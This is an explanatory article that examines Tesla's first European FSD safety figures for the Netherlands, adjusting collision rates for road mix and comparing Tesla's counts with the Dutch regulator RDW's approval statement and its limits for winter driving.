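Tesla's headline figure for the Netherlands was 3.5 times fewer collisions with FSD than with hand driving. Owners drove 70% of their FSD distance on highways, compared with 51% of their hand-driven distance, so the mix of roads explains part of the difference. On the same mix, hand-driven cars would have had 8.4 collisions, while cars using FSD had three, which is 64% fewer. The uncertainty interval runs from 93% fewer to 4% more, so the first eight weeks of data do not quite rule out that FSD made no difference.

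By late August, FSD had 12 collisions against 40.5 expected, or 70% fewer, with an interval from 48% to 85%. Chance can no longer explain the difference. A forecast based on the North American data would have been about 50% fewer, so FSD did at least as well in Europe as forecast. According to Vasquez's *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report*, the European version monitors drivers more strictly. People who have just started using a system may also watch it more closely. The comparison has the same selection effects as Tesla's American figures, since owners still chose when to switch FSD on.

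EVwire (2026) reported no FSD collisions in 41.9 million highway kilometres through 26 July. Four weeks later, the count was three in 65.5 million. These collisions do not necessarily mean the system became less safe in August, because zero collisions in 41.9 million kilometres was compatible with a rate of up to one every 14 million.

Vasquez notes that Tesla did not report how severe the collisions were or give any information about takeovers before the collisions it counted as manual. She also says the count includes every parking-lot scrape. That is unlikely, because hand-driven cars had only about 0.8 collisions per million miles, close to the rate Tesla's dossier implies for European collisions that meet its "major" or "minor" thresholds.

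According to the Dutch regulator RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system over the same period "without any relevant incidents". Tesla counted three collisions over almost the same distance. Both accounts can be true if RDW did not consider those collisions relevant, but its explanation doesn't define "relevant". RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, so it should be able to check later counts sooner.

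RDW also applied a different standard for approval from the one in Tesla's headline. It concluded that FSD is "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems", partly because the car monitors the driver continuously and strictly. The European results, like the American ones, therefore reflect the combined performance of the software and the driver supervising it.

The data also stop in August. Tesla's fixed-route tests in European cities had similar pass rates in clear weather (98.3%), rain (98.9%) and fog (98.6%), but Alvarez's breakdown has no figure for snow. Vasquez reports that Nordic regulators have raised concerns about icy roads. The conservative Bayesian method helps least when inferring winter safety from summer data. Comparing collisions in Estonia and Lithuania between December and March with those of hand-driven Teslas on the same days would give a first estimate of the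 collision rate on snow and ice.
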